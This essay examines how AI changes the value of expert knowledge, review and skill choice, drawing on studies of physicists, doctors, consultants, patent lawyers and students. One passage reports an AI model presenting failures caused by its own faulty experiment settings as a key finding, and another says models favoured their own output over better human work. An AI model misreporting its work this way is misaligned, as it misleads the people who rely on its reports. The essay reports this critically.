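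This reply combines three abilities: knowing the answer to a question, judging someone else's answer, and knowing which question to ask. AI doesn't threaten all three equally, and the value of judging its answers depends on how often they are wrong.

### What an expert's review is worth

Suppose a firm can ask either an expert or an outsider to check AI's work. For each item, the expert's extra knowledge is worth

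*V* = *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *p* is AI's error rate, *d* is the extra share of errors that the expert catches compared with the outsider, and *L* is the cost of an uncaught error. If the outsider catches 30 percent of errors and the expert catches 80 percent, *d* is 50 percentage points. If an uncaught error costs $10,000, expertise is worth $1,000 per item when AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, but $50 when it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

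If the expert costs $100 more per item than the outsider, the firm should hire her at the higher error rate but not at the lower one. At an error rate of 1 percent, she would be worth the money only if a mistake cost more than $20,000.

Experts may keep their jobs if there is more work to review, but still earn less. If AI becomes so cheap that firms produce twenty times as many items, the total value of expert review returns to its earlier level. But no firm will pay more than $50 per item for the expert's advantage, so she earns less per hour unless she learns to check faster.

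The other two terms can also change as AI improves. People may trust a more reliable system with more important work, which raises *L*. The remaining errors may be ones that only experts can catch, which raises *d*, or ones that nobody can catch, which lowers it. The alternative to an expert reviewer may also be a second AI model. If that model catches 70 percent of errors, *d* falls to 10 points and, at the higher error rate, the expert's review is worth $200 instead of $1,000.

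Somebody also has to estimate the error rate. An expert can do this from a sample, which takes far fewer experts than checking everything, but it may not be easy. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Stakes, liability and licences

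Expert review keeps its value longest where mistakes are very expensive. If an error in a bridge design costs $1 million, the same expert's review is worth $5,000 per design even when AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time. Even a high error rate may not justify paying a specialist if a firm can correct mistakes the next morning, as it can on most web pages.

An accountant is liable for the audits she signs, so her client buys a promise of compensation for errors as well as her knowledge. She needs expertise to know when it is safe to sign. But an AI company could make the same promise if it knew its error rate well enough. If 1 percent of its audits contained an error and each error cost $10,000, it would expect to pay out $100 per audit and could add that to its price. Clients who only wanted the compensation would then no longer need the accountant.

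Licensing can keep experts in demand even if AI makes no mistakes. If the law requires a doctor's signature on a prescription, patients have to pay for the signature whether or not the doctor improves the decision. The doctor then earns a premium for holding a licence rather than for better judgement. The rule protects everyone who holds the licence, so it gives nobody a reason to know more than the licence requires.

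### Knowing the answer

AI now matches or beats specialists on some problems with definite answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists in fields from fluid dynamics to black holes. Without AI, a leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need much longer. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average. It solved 46 without web access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the research literature.

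Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of these problems. Learning a specialty takes years, which used to keep physicists from doing calculations in each other's fields. For problems like these, that barrier has largely gone. The best open-weight model they tested, which anyone can download, solved 27 with web access, so the result depends on having a leading model. They ran each model only once per condition, so small differences in score may be due to chance.

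The problems did not require great originality. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. Supervisors have traditionally given such exercises to new graduate students. Chandra and colleagues write that this now makes sense only as a way for the student to learn, since nobody needs a student to get the result.

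In medicine, the results are also impressive, but the comparison with specialists is weaker. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced a benchmark based on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A doctor or an AI system decides which questions to ask and tests to order, and when to settle on a diagnosis, while a language model supplies the findings from the case. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported that its system MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents deliberate like a panel of doctors, diagnosed 83 percent of these cases correctly, compared with 36 percent for doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

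These doctors were generalists. *Better than a doctor* (Park, iNews24, 2026) reports the objection that hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The study therefore doesn't show that AI diagnoses heart disease better than a cardiologist. It does suggest that a family doctor with such a system could keep some patients she now refers, so cardiologists might lose work even if they are still better at diagnosing heart disease. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. A study with real patients is to follow at a Boston hospital.

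The gap may already be wider. Sizov (2026), reporting on the Microsoft study for InternetUA, writes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the best results used GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are older than the model that solved the physics problems.

### Judging the answer

The 2023 experiment with 758 BCG consultants also showed how badly people can misjudge AI's answers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the paper by Dell'Acqua and other researchers, is named for the uneven line between what AI can and can't do. GPT-4 helped consultants with tasks it could do, such as developing ideas for a new product. But on a business problem that looked just as suitable and that GPT-4 got wrong, consultants did about 19 percentage points worse with AI than without it, Brookings reports.

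A drop of 19 points implies that at least 19 in every 100 consultants would have solved the problem by themselves and failed because they had AI. They knew enough to find the answer but didn't use that knowledge to check the AI's. This counts against Brookings's argument that the consultants lacked the expertise to spot the errors. Current models might well solve that problem, but the result is still a warning that *d* depends on whether experts check as well as on what they know.

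Experts may also reject correct answers. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was correct. Finding these errors took expertise, but anyone relying on the experts' original solutions would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The best models' remaining mistakes were also hard to see. Chandra and colleagues call those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 subtle, whereas weaker models made some that would have been obvious to an expert.

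Expert judgement seems more useful on work that has no single right answer. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. By that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on a second AI model as the reviewer.

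*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who had run such experiments would probably have checked the settings before believing the report, but a reader without that experience might have accepted it.

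Epoch's result is good evidence that its staff still have to correct AI's work, but "none on any task" needs some qualification. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If a test drops each task that AI masters, people will always look necessary for the tasks that remain. Employers may also accept lower-quality work than Epoch does. In November, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Progress is also quick, since the best score in October was 65 percent, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable.

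### When doctors review AI's diagnoses

The formula so far doesn't account for reviewers making AI's work worse. Two studies of doctors suggest that this can happen, though both used AI that is now several years old.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let a random half use ChatGPT as well as their usual references. The doctors with ChatGPT scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. ChatGPT alone, prompted by the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with ChatGPT would have scored higher by adopting its answers than by combining them with their own reasoning.

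Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that seeing AI's predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average, even though the predictions were better than those of most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave AI's assessment too little weight relative to their own, and treated it as an independent second opinion even though both were based on the same image. Seeing the patient's clinical history did help, so the radiologists could use information that AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or AI than to both.

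To allow for this, the formula needs a second term:

*V* = *p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

Here *f* is the share of the AI's correct answers that the expert changes to wrong ones, assuming an outsider would have left them alone. Suppose *f* is 2 percent and the other numbers stay the same.

| AI's error rate | Gain from errors caught | Loss from correct answers changed | Value of the review |
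|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,000 | $160 | $840 |
| 5% | $250 | $190 | $60 |
| 1% | $50 | $198 | −$148 |

An expert whose review improves one AI system's output can make its successor's output worse, even though her skill hasn't changed. To remain useful, she has to overrule the new system less readily, or review only the cases where she has knowledge it lacks.

Doctors still have reason to review AI diagnoses, because MAI-DxO was wrong in 17 percent of the difficult cases and a good reviewer could catch some of those errors. But the comparison with generalists working alone doesn't show whether specialists would have caught them, or how many correct diagnoses they would have rejected.

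### Choosing the question

Experts may be harder to replace in deciding what to work on. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist has a definite calculation to do only late in a project, after choosing a theory, asking a good question about it and turning that question into something she can calculate. If the calculation is too hard, a good researcher finds an easier problem that is just as interesting. In their experience, current AI agents are bad at this. When asked for new problems, the agents dwell on details that people would find dull. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions that they couldn't quantify and other physicists may not share.

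AI agents have reportedly solved important open problems in mathematics, in some cases for people with no formal mathematical expertise. Mathematicians had already posed many of these problems, and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, so amateurs can succeed without knowing which question to ask or how to judge the answer. Experts' advantage is least protected in fields where the problems are already agreed and answers can be checked automatically.

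Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tried to measure the ability to choose questions. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of American politics and compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist. Without knowing which was which, doctoral students and AI models read the proposals in pairs and judged which had the more convincing design and which would teach them more about something important.

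The judges preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 percent of the time. Nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 beat him on design, but most proposed less valuable questions than he did. But the judges had no consistent view of what makes a question valuable. The students didn't agree with one another, so Hall and Myers can't tell whether the models lack judgement or there is no shared standard for them to meet. If there is none, scholars may earn a premium for choosing questions partly because their colleagues trust them.

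Hong and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern at Epoch, where AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. The two tests had different standards, since a political scientist can admire a design on paper without knowing whether it will work with the available data, while Epoch's staff needed a plan they could use. Neither result supports a general rule that AI will design studies while people choose the questions.

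The evidence is just as mixed in AI research. According to a P-Zero analysis cited by Hall and Myers, AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a new training technique, and the best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the improvement human researchers had recently found. Recognising a promising experiment may be easier than thinking of one, which could explain part of the difference.

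Even if people remain better than AI at choosing questions, that work may employ fewer experts than answering them did. Suppose a physicist used to spend one day choosing a problem and four days on the calculation. If AI does the calculation, she can pursue five problems in the same time. Unless universities and funders want five times as many results, they need fewer physicists, and they may not keep those whose main strength was calculating.

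## Choosing what to learn

AI has made difficult calculations, a skill that physicists spent years learning, less valuable. People choosing a field now can't know which skills will lose their value next, but they can work out how much that risk should matter to them. It matters less to a surgeon close to retirement than to a student about to start medical school.

### The value of a skill that may become obsolete

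If a skill earns a premium every year until it suddenly becomes obsolete, its value today is

*V* = *A* / (*r* + *λ*)

Here *A* is the annual premium, *r* is the discount rate (the return the worker could earn by investing elsewhere), and *λ* is the chance each year that the skill becomes obsolete. A higher *λ* works like a higher discount rate, because both make distant years count for less. The figures below assume a discount rate of 5 percent and are illustrations, not estimates for any real occupation.

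| Skill | Annual premium | Yearly chance of obsolescence | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | $20,000 | 5% | $200,000 |
| Deep | $20,000 | 20% | $80,000 |
| Broad | $10,000 | 2% | about $143,000 |

The deep skill is worth more than the broad one as long as its chance of becoming obsolete stays below about 9 percent a year. But this threshold assumes that the broad skill is much less likely to become obsolete, which is doubtful. Hasan and colleagues argue that language models reduce the cost of "generalist cognition". If both skills were equally likely to become obsolete, the deep one would always be worth twice as much.

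Nobody knows *λ* for a real skill. Suppose 5 percent and 20 percent seem equally likely. The deep skill would be worth $200,000 at the lower rate and $80,000 at the higher one, an average of $140,000, which almost matches the broad skill. If *λ* were known to be 12.5 percent, the average of the two rates, the deep skill would be worth only $114,000, clearly less than the broad one. An uncertain forecast is therefore a weaker argument against depth than a firm forecast of the same average risk, though a worker who can't afford the worse outcome may still prefer the broad skill.

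The formula also assumes that the worker already has the skill and will never retire. Dropping these assumptions changes how much the risk matters, as these values for the $20,000 premium show:

| | 5% chance a year | 20% chance a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skill, no retirement | $200,000 | $80,000 | −60% |
| Has the skill, five years to retirement | $78,700 | $59,500 | −24% |
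| Needs six years of training first | $109,700 | $15,600 | −86% |

The student in the last row loses most because, at a 20 percent risk each year, the skill has about a one in four chance of lasting until she finishes training. The figure excludes tuition and the pay she gives up while studying.

Real skills usually lose value more gradually than this, and a worker whose skill has lost its value can often earn something from another skill. How much she can earn depends on how easily she can switch to other work.

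### What happened when earlier skills lost value

Adobe Flash was once a common tool for making website animations and games. In 2010, Apple made clear that it would not support Flash on the iPhone. Horton and Tambe studied the effects on an online labour market in *The Death of a Technical Skill*. Clients posted far fewer Flash jobs, but hourly wages hardly changed. The number of people offering Flash work fell along with demand, as newcomers learned something else and established developers moved to other tools.

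These developers could move because clients still wanted closely related skills, which a programmer can learn fairly quickly. The stable wage doesn't account for the time they spent retraining. Workers would have a harder time if AI took over their old skill and its nearest replacements at the same time, as it does for the "trapped" workers in Freund and Mann's projections.

Experts can lose income even when a new technology is good for their field. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations' tasks and linked the results to American workers' earnings records. Technologies that replaced labour predicted lower earnings for workers of all kinds. Technologies that made labour more productive were associated with higher employment and total pay in an occupation, but its older and better-paid workers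 tended to lose earnings. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to skills tied to a particular generation of technology, which a new tool can make less useful even as it creates more work. So choosing a field that AI will improve rather than replace is not enough to protect an expert's pay advantage.

Deep domain skills can also make it harder to move into other work, as Yiu and colleagues (2026) found among freelancers. This fits Ek's finding that specialists in declining routine work mostly stayed and fell behind. A specialist who loses her premium may therefore also have a worse fallback than a generalist, so the formula probably overstates the value of deep skills by treating all workers alike after the loss.

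### Depth, breadth and neighbouring skills

In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) found that fast change favoured specialists among theoretical mathematicians, even though specialists' knowledge might be expected to go out of date sooner. They studied the effects of the Soviet Union's collapse, which gave mathematicians elsewhere access to a large body of Soviet research and sped up change in the branches where Soviet mathematicians had been strong. Specialists gained an advantage in these branches because they could understand and use the new results. Generalists did better where change was slower and they could draw on ideas from several areas.

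The new results built on what the specialists already knew, whereas Apple's decision made Flash developers' knowledge useless. A fast-changing field may therefore reward depth if new knowledge adds to the old, but not if it replaces the old. AI might also weaken the specialists' advantage by helping generalists understand new research. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to the physics problems suggest that it can apply specialised literature, but they don't show whether generalists or specialists would benefit more from its help. The study also measured creative research, not pay.

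A common recommendation is to learn one field deeply and add skills from neighbouring fields. The marketing specialists at IG provide some support for this advice, since AI let them do neighbouring work they hadn't mastered.

There is less evidence that combining skills raises pay. AI-related projects on Upwork combine tasks in more unusual ways but pay hardly more per hour. None of these studies compared people who added neighbouring skills with people who spent the same time going deeper in one field, which would be the best test of the recommendation.

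A neighbouring skill may also be useful as a fallback. Suppose the main skill has a 10 percent chance of becoming obsolete each year, and the neighbouring skill would be worth $60,000 on the day that happened. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the fallback is worth

$60,000 × 0.10 / (0.05 + 0.10) = $40,000

today. If there is an even chance that the same advance in AI makes both skills obsolete, the fallback is worth only half as much. Skills that are very similar to each other are easy to combine but offer poor insurance. A tax lawyer who learns to advise clients in person may be better protected than one who learns another area of tax law, even if the latter takes less time.

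For a specialist like the lawyer in the earlier example, learning a dissimilar skill limits the possible losses but takes time away from the skill that earns the premium.

### Patent lawyers who used AI for three months

Anyone planning to learn a skill now has to allow for learning it with AI. The BCG consultants gained no lasting knowledge from a few hours with ChatGPT. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. They randomly assigned 90 to receive an AI writing tool that Google was developing, while the other 43 worked with their usual legal software.

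According to Park Jeong-hwan's (2026) summary of the study for the Korean programming forum PyTorchKR, the lawyers drafted parts of a patent application after about 10 days and again after about 90, and only the AI group could use the tool. At the end, everyone corrected a faulty draft without AI. Patent lawyers have to notice, for example, words like "must" and "essential" that can narrow a patent's protection unnecessarily. Two lawyers from another firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI.

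The table shows how much better the AI group did, in standard deviations. Seniors are lawyers with at least seven years' experience.

| Test | Advantage of the AI group |
|---|---|
| Drafting with AI after 10 days | 0.34 |
| Drafting with AI after 90 days | 0.38 |
| Correcting a draft without AI, all lawyers | 0.32 |
| Correcting a draft without AI, seniors only | 0.45 |
| Correcting a draft without AI, juniors only | none on average |

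*Human Advancement* (2026), The Signal's newsletter on work and education, gives the overall figure for the test without AI, which suggests that using AI didn't make these lawyers worse at reviewing on average. Juniors had gained the most while drafting with AI. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that in the test without it, they did no better on average than juniors who had never had the tool, though they had more strong scores and more low ones.

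Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in written answers quoted in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He thinks only lawyers who already had a basic mental model of the work could use AI to improve their own skill.

That may be right, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Only 24 juniors took the test without AI, and 7 of them came from the group that had worked without the tool. If juniors' scores varied about as much as those of the whole comparison group, the margin of error would be roughly 0.9 standard deviations, so juniors might have gained as much as seniors or lost a good deal. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), Autor's preregistered plan, allowed for up to 350 participants.

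The juniors had gained most in drafting, but the last test measured how well they could correct a draft. Nobody in the AI group had to draft a patent without AI, so the results don't show how much of that gain would have lasted. Correcting a draft is still a useful test, since lawyers who use AI will have to do a lot of it.

Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that only 91 lawyers completed all the tests. The completion rate was similar in both groups, which reduces the risk that dropouts caused the result. Google paid for the study and employs six of the seven authors, and the participating firms draft patents for Google. Because the grading was blind, Google's interest is less likely to have influenced the scores.

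Even a lasting improvement in drafting would be worth less if clients no longer needed lawyers to draft. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers at Google and Meta said experienced attorneys often prefer AI's drafts in blind tests. Both companies develop AI, so these statements need independent confirmation. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), most AI systems also scored higher than a skilled human drafter, but an AI model did the scoring. Still, a junior lawyer choosing what to practise has reason to expect drafting to lose value sooner than reviewing.

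### Students and doctors tested without AI

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), students learned more with AI in a smaller task. The 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. In a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, its lead was still 5.1 points. Students with AI worked about as long as the others, but spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up.

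In Contractor and Reyes's study, about half of the students who used ChatGPT used it mainly as a tutor, and about a third had it do the work for them. The students who used it as a tutor kept their higher test scores a week later. Those who had it do the work wrote better essays at first, but lost this advantage when they had to write without it. Since students chose how to use AI, the more motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Gains tended to be larger among students with better grades, which is consistent with Autor's view that prior knowledge helps people learn from AI.

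Each test had five multiple-choice questions, so the tests mostly measured codified knowledge. They don't show whether students would develop the practical judgement of a lawyer or doctor. AI may be particularly good at teaching codified knowledge, which it also makes less scarce.

Other results are less encouraging. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant did substantially worse in a later test without it. Even experienced workers may lose skill. Scientific American describes a Polish study of doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. After they started using AI on some days, they did significantly worse on the days without it. The study compared two periods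 rather than randomly chosen groups, so a change in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) suggests why people may stop learning even when AI gives good advice. If AI is usually right, it makes sense to follow it in each case, but a person who always does so gets no practice at deciding alone. In the paper's model, people become experts by working without AI on problems that it can't solve.

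The paper cites an experiment in which people withheld judgement 35 percent of the time without AI and 1 percent of the time when AI advice appeared automatically. Rewards for accuracy made people with AI more careful, but they still withheld judgement far less often than people without it. The advice was almost always wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a reliable system. The results suggest that people can think for themselves when using AI but often choose not to.

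The findings of these studies conflict less if how people use AI matters more than whether they have it. A student who asks why an answer is right still has to think about the subject, whereas an engineer who copies working code may not. But nobody in these experiments was randomly assigned to ask for explanations rather than answers, so this is likely but not established.

### Subjects that AI teaches well and then replaces

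*Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models a school that responds to how well AI helps it teach but ignores how AI will affect wages. Suppose an hour of programming lessons adds $10 to a student's later pay, while an hour of negotiation practice adds $12. If AI doubles how much programming she learns in an hour, the school expects that hour to be worth $20 and teaches more programming. But if AI also cuts the value of programming skills by 60 percent, the hour is worth only $8, less than the $12 she would have gained from practising negotiation.

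In Peterson's model, this mistake grows as employers use more AI. It is also worse if AI removes the difficult work through which students develop persistence, because the school counts the higher test scores but not the lost persistence. In another version of the model, workers with medium skill lose most. For example, basic programming knowledge might help people direct AI and advanced knowledge might stay scarce, while AI replaces the programmers in between. A student who stopped halfway would then have paid for training without reaching the level that earns a premium.

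The argument depends on AI replacing the same skills that it teaches well. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help them teach various skills and used a language model to rank which skills AI would replace over the next five to ten years. Across 90 skills, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.377, where 1 means identical rankings. This is weak support. Each educator rated eight skills, so each skill received fewer than two ratings on average, and both measures were predictions. The link is plausible for skills with fixed procedures and easily checked answers, which help AI both teach and perform a skill.

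School tests may also reward the wrong skills. The Signal reports a trial at Bocconi University in which ChatGPT raised students' scores on a business case by 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Training in causal reasoning made their ideas more diverse but slightly lowered their scores. A student who judged the training by these scores would have thought it useless.

Peterson compares his school with one that correctly predicts AI's effect on wages, but no real school can do that. A school that overestimated AI would make the opposite mistake and stop teaching skills that would have kept their value.

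### Skills that depend on first-hand experience

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that some skills will stay valuable however cheap AI becomes. He separates what people can learn from records, such as legal rules, from what they can learn only through first-hand experience, such as how to notice that a pupil has stopped listening or how to give a patient bad news. Wong argues that AI can't acquire these first-hand skills because no training data contain the experience behind them.

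His model combines first-hand skill and skill learned from records much as Levy Yeyati and colleagues combine practice and study. If the two skills have equal weight and are complements, with an exponent of −1, a person with 4 units of each produces 4 units of output. AI with no first-hand skill produces nothing, however much it has learned from records. But if the two skills can substitute for each other, with an exponent of 0.5, AI with 16 units of skill from records and no first-hand skill also produces 4. First-hand skill therefore protects workers permanently only in tasks where nothing else can substitute for it.

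As AI makes other work cheaper, people in the model spend a larger share of their money on these protected tasks. First-hand skill is in limited supply, so its wage rises, and Wong concludes that workers should invest more in it. The return to skill learned from records first falls, as AI takes over routine mental work, and later recovers, because people still need it for tasks that also require experience. So in this model, a doctor would be wrong to neglect medical knowledge just because AI has it too.

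Wong measured how much 746 occupations rely on dealing with people. Those that rely on it heavily tend to have higher AI exposure, mostly because they also involve a lot of complex mental work. Nurses, teachers and managers are as exposed as some clerks and paralegals but work much more with people. This is a useful criticism of exposure measures, but it doesn't show that AI can't learn to deal with people or that nurses will keep their pay.

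Wong's case for a permanent limit is weaker. His example is IKEA, which introduced a customer-service chatbot and retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design consultants. This shows that people were useful for design work at the time, but not that AI could never do it. AI developers can collect new recordings and train models by letting them interact with people. A model may not need the experience if it can learn to produce the same results, as the customer-support assistant did from agents' chats.

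First-hand experience also isn't the same as narrow expertise. A nurse who has spent years treating a particular group of patients has a scarce skill, but a salesperson can be very good with people without having one.

### Students

Students have the most to lose from misjudging how AI will affect a specialty, because they earn its wage premium only after training. Courses that offer useful qualifications along the way are safer than those that offer one only at the end. A nurse, for example, can start work and specialise later, after seeing how AI has changed the job.

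Even students who learn broadly need to know at least one field well enough to judge AI's work, and no experiment described here shows that broad knowledge without depth earns more. AI making a subject easy to learn isn't enough reason to choose it, since it becomes easier for everyone else too.

The evidence on how to use AI for studying is better. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, undergraduates who asked AI for explanations did better later than those who had it do the work. Brookings' *Repaying the inheritance* (2026) recommends learning the basics without AI first, as children learn arithmetic before they use calculators. This is sensible for skills students will need to check AI's answers, but the undergraduates in the experiment learned more when they used AI from the start, so the evidence doesn't support banning it completely from early learning.

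Autor and Thompson are confident that most adults will still work, but less so for 2040, when today's twenty-year-olds will be in their thirties. A student can reasonably plan for a first job, but has little basis for expecting a specialism to last an entire career.

### Early-career specialists

Finding a job in which to learn has become harder. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll data for millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among less exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The comparison doesn't prove that AI caused the whole gap, but it is consistent with the fall in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI.

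For those who do find work, Levy Yeyati and colleagues' estimates suggest that early experience now adds more to pay than it used to, so it may be worth accepting a lower salary for better training. Suppose a job pays $5,000 less for two years but raises later pay by $3,000 a year for as long as the skill lasts. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the job is worth taking if the chance of the skill becoming obsolete in any year is below about 16 percent. In Ide's model, the best mentors pass on the most valuable skills, so a newcomer has reason to ask who will supervise her as well as what the job pays.

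She will also need time to practise. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke tasks into parts, directed AI and reviewed its work critically. Novices more often copied its output or left the task to it. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to complete less of the task. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that people who take time to master the material may fall behind colleagues who use AI to produce more.

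An individual can try a problem before looking at AI's answer, but her employer decides whether she has time. Brookings recommends that firms set aside parts of early training for work without AI. The patent experiment makes this worth testing, but it included too few juniors to show that firms need such a rule. Some of the practice will be wasted if AI soon reviews work better than senior lawyers do. Otherwise, a junior who never practised will lack the skill that clients still pay for. Since she can't know which will happen, practising reviewing and making decisions without AI makes more sense than practising routine drafting.

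### Established experts

An expert close to retirement usually has little reason to start again in another field. If she has five years left, her premium of $20,000 a year is worth $59,500 even at a 20 percent yearly chance of obsolescence. A new skill that pays $10,000 a year and has a 2 percent yearly chance of obsolescence would be worth about $42,000 to her if she could learn it at once, and less if she had to stop working to train. Someone with 40 years left would get about $134,000 from the same skill. But a 40-year-old expert may still have 25 years left, so a high chance of obsolescence threatens her premium almost as much as it threatens a beginner's.

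For most established experts, the best first step is to learn to use AI in their own field. After three months of using AI, the senior patent lawyers did better on the test without it, and their group was larger than the juniors'. The Polish doctors' results suggest that experts should also keep doing some work without AI, especially if they may have to take over when it fails. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens over a career.

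Kogan and colleagues' results for older and better-paid workers suggest that using AI well won't necessarily protect an expert's pay. An expert who earns a high premium can save part of it while it lasts. The savings will be useful whether AI replaces her skill next year or never, whereas retraining helps only if she picks a field in which people still have an advantage over AI.
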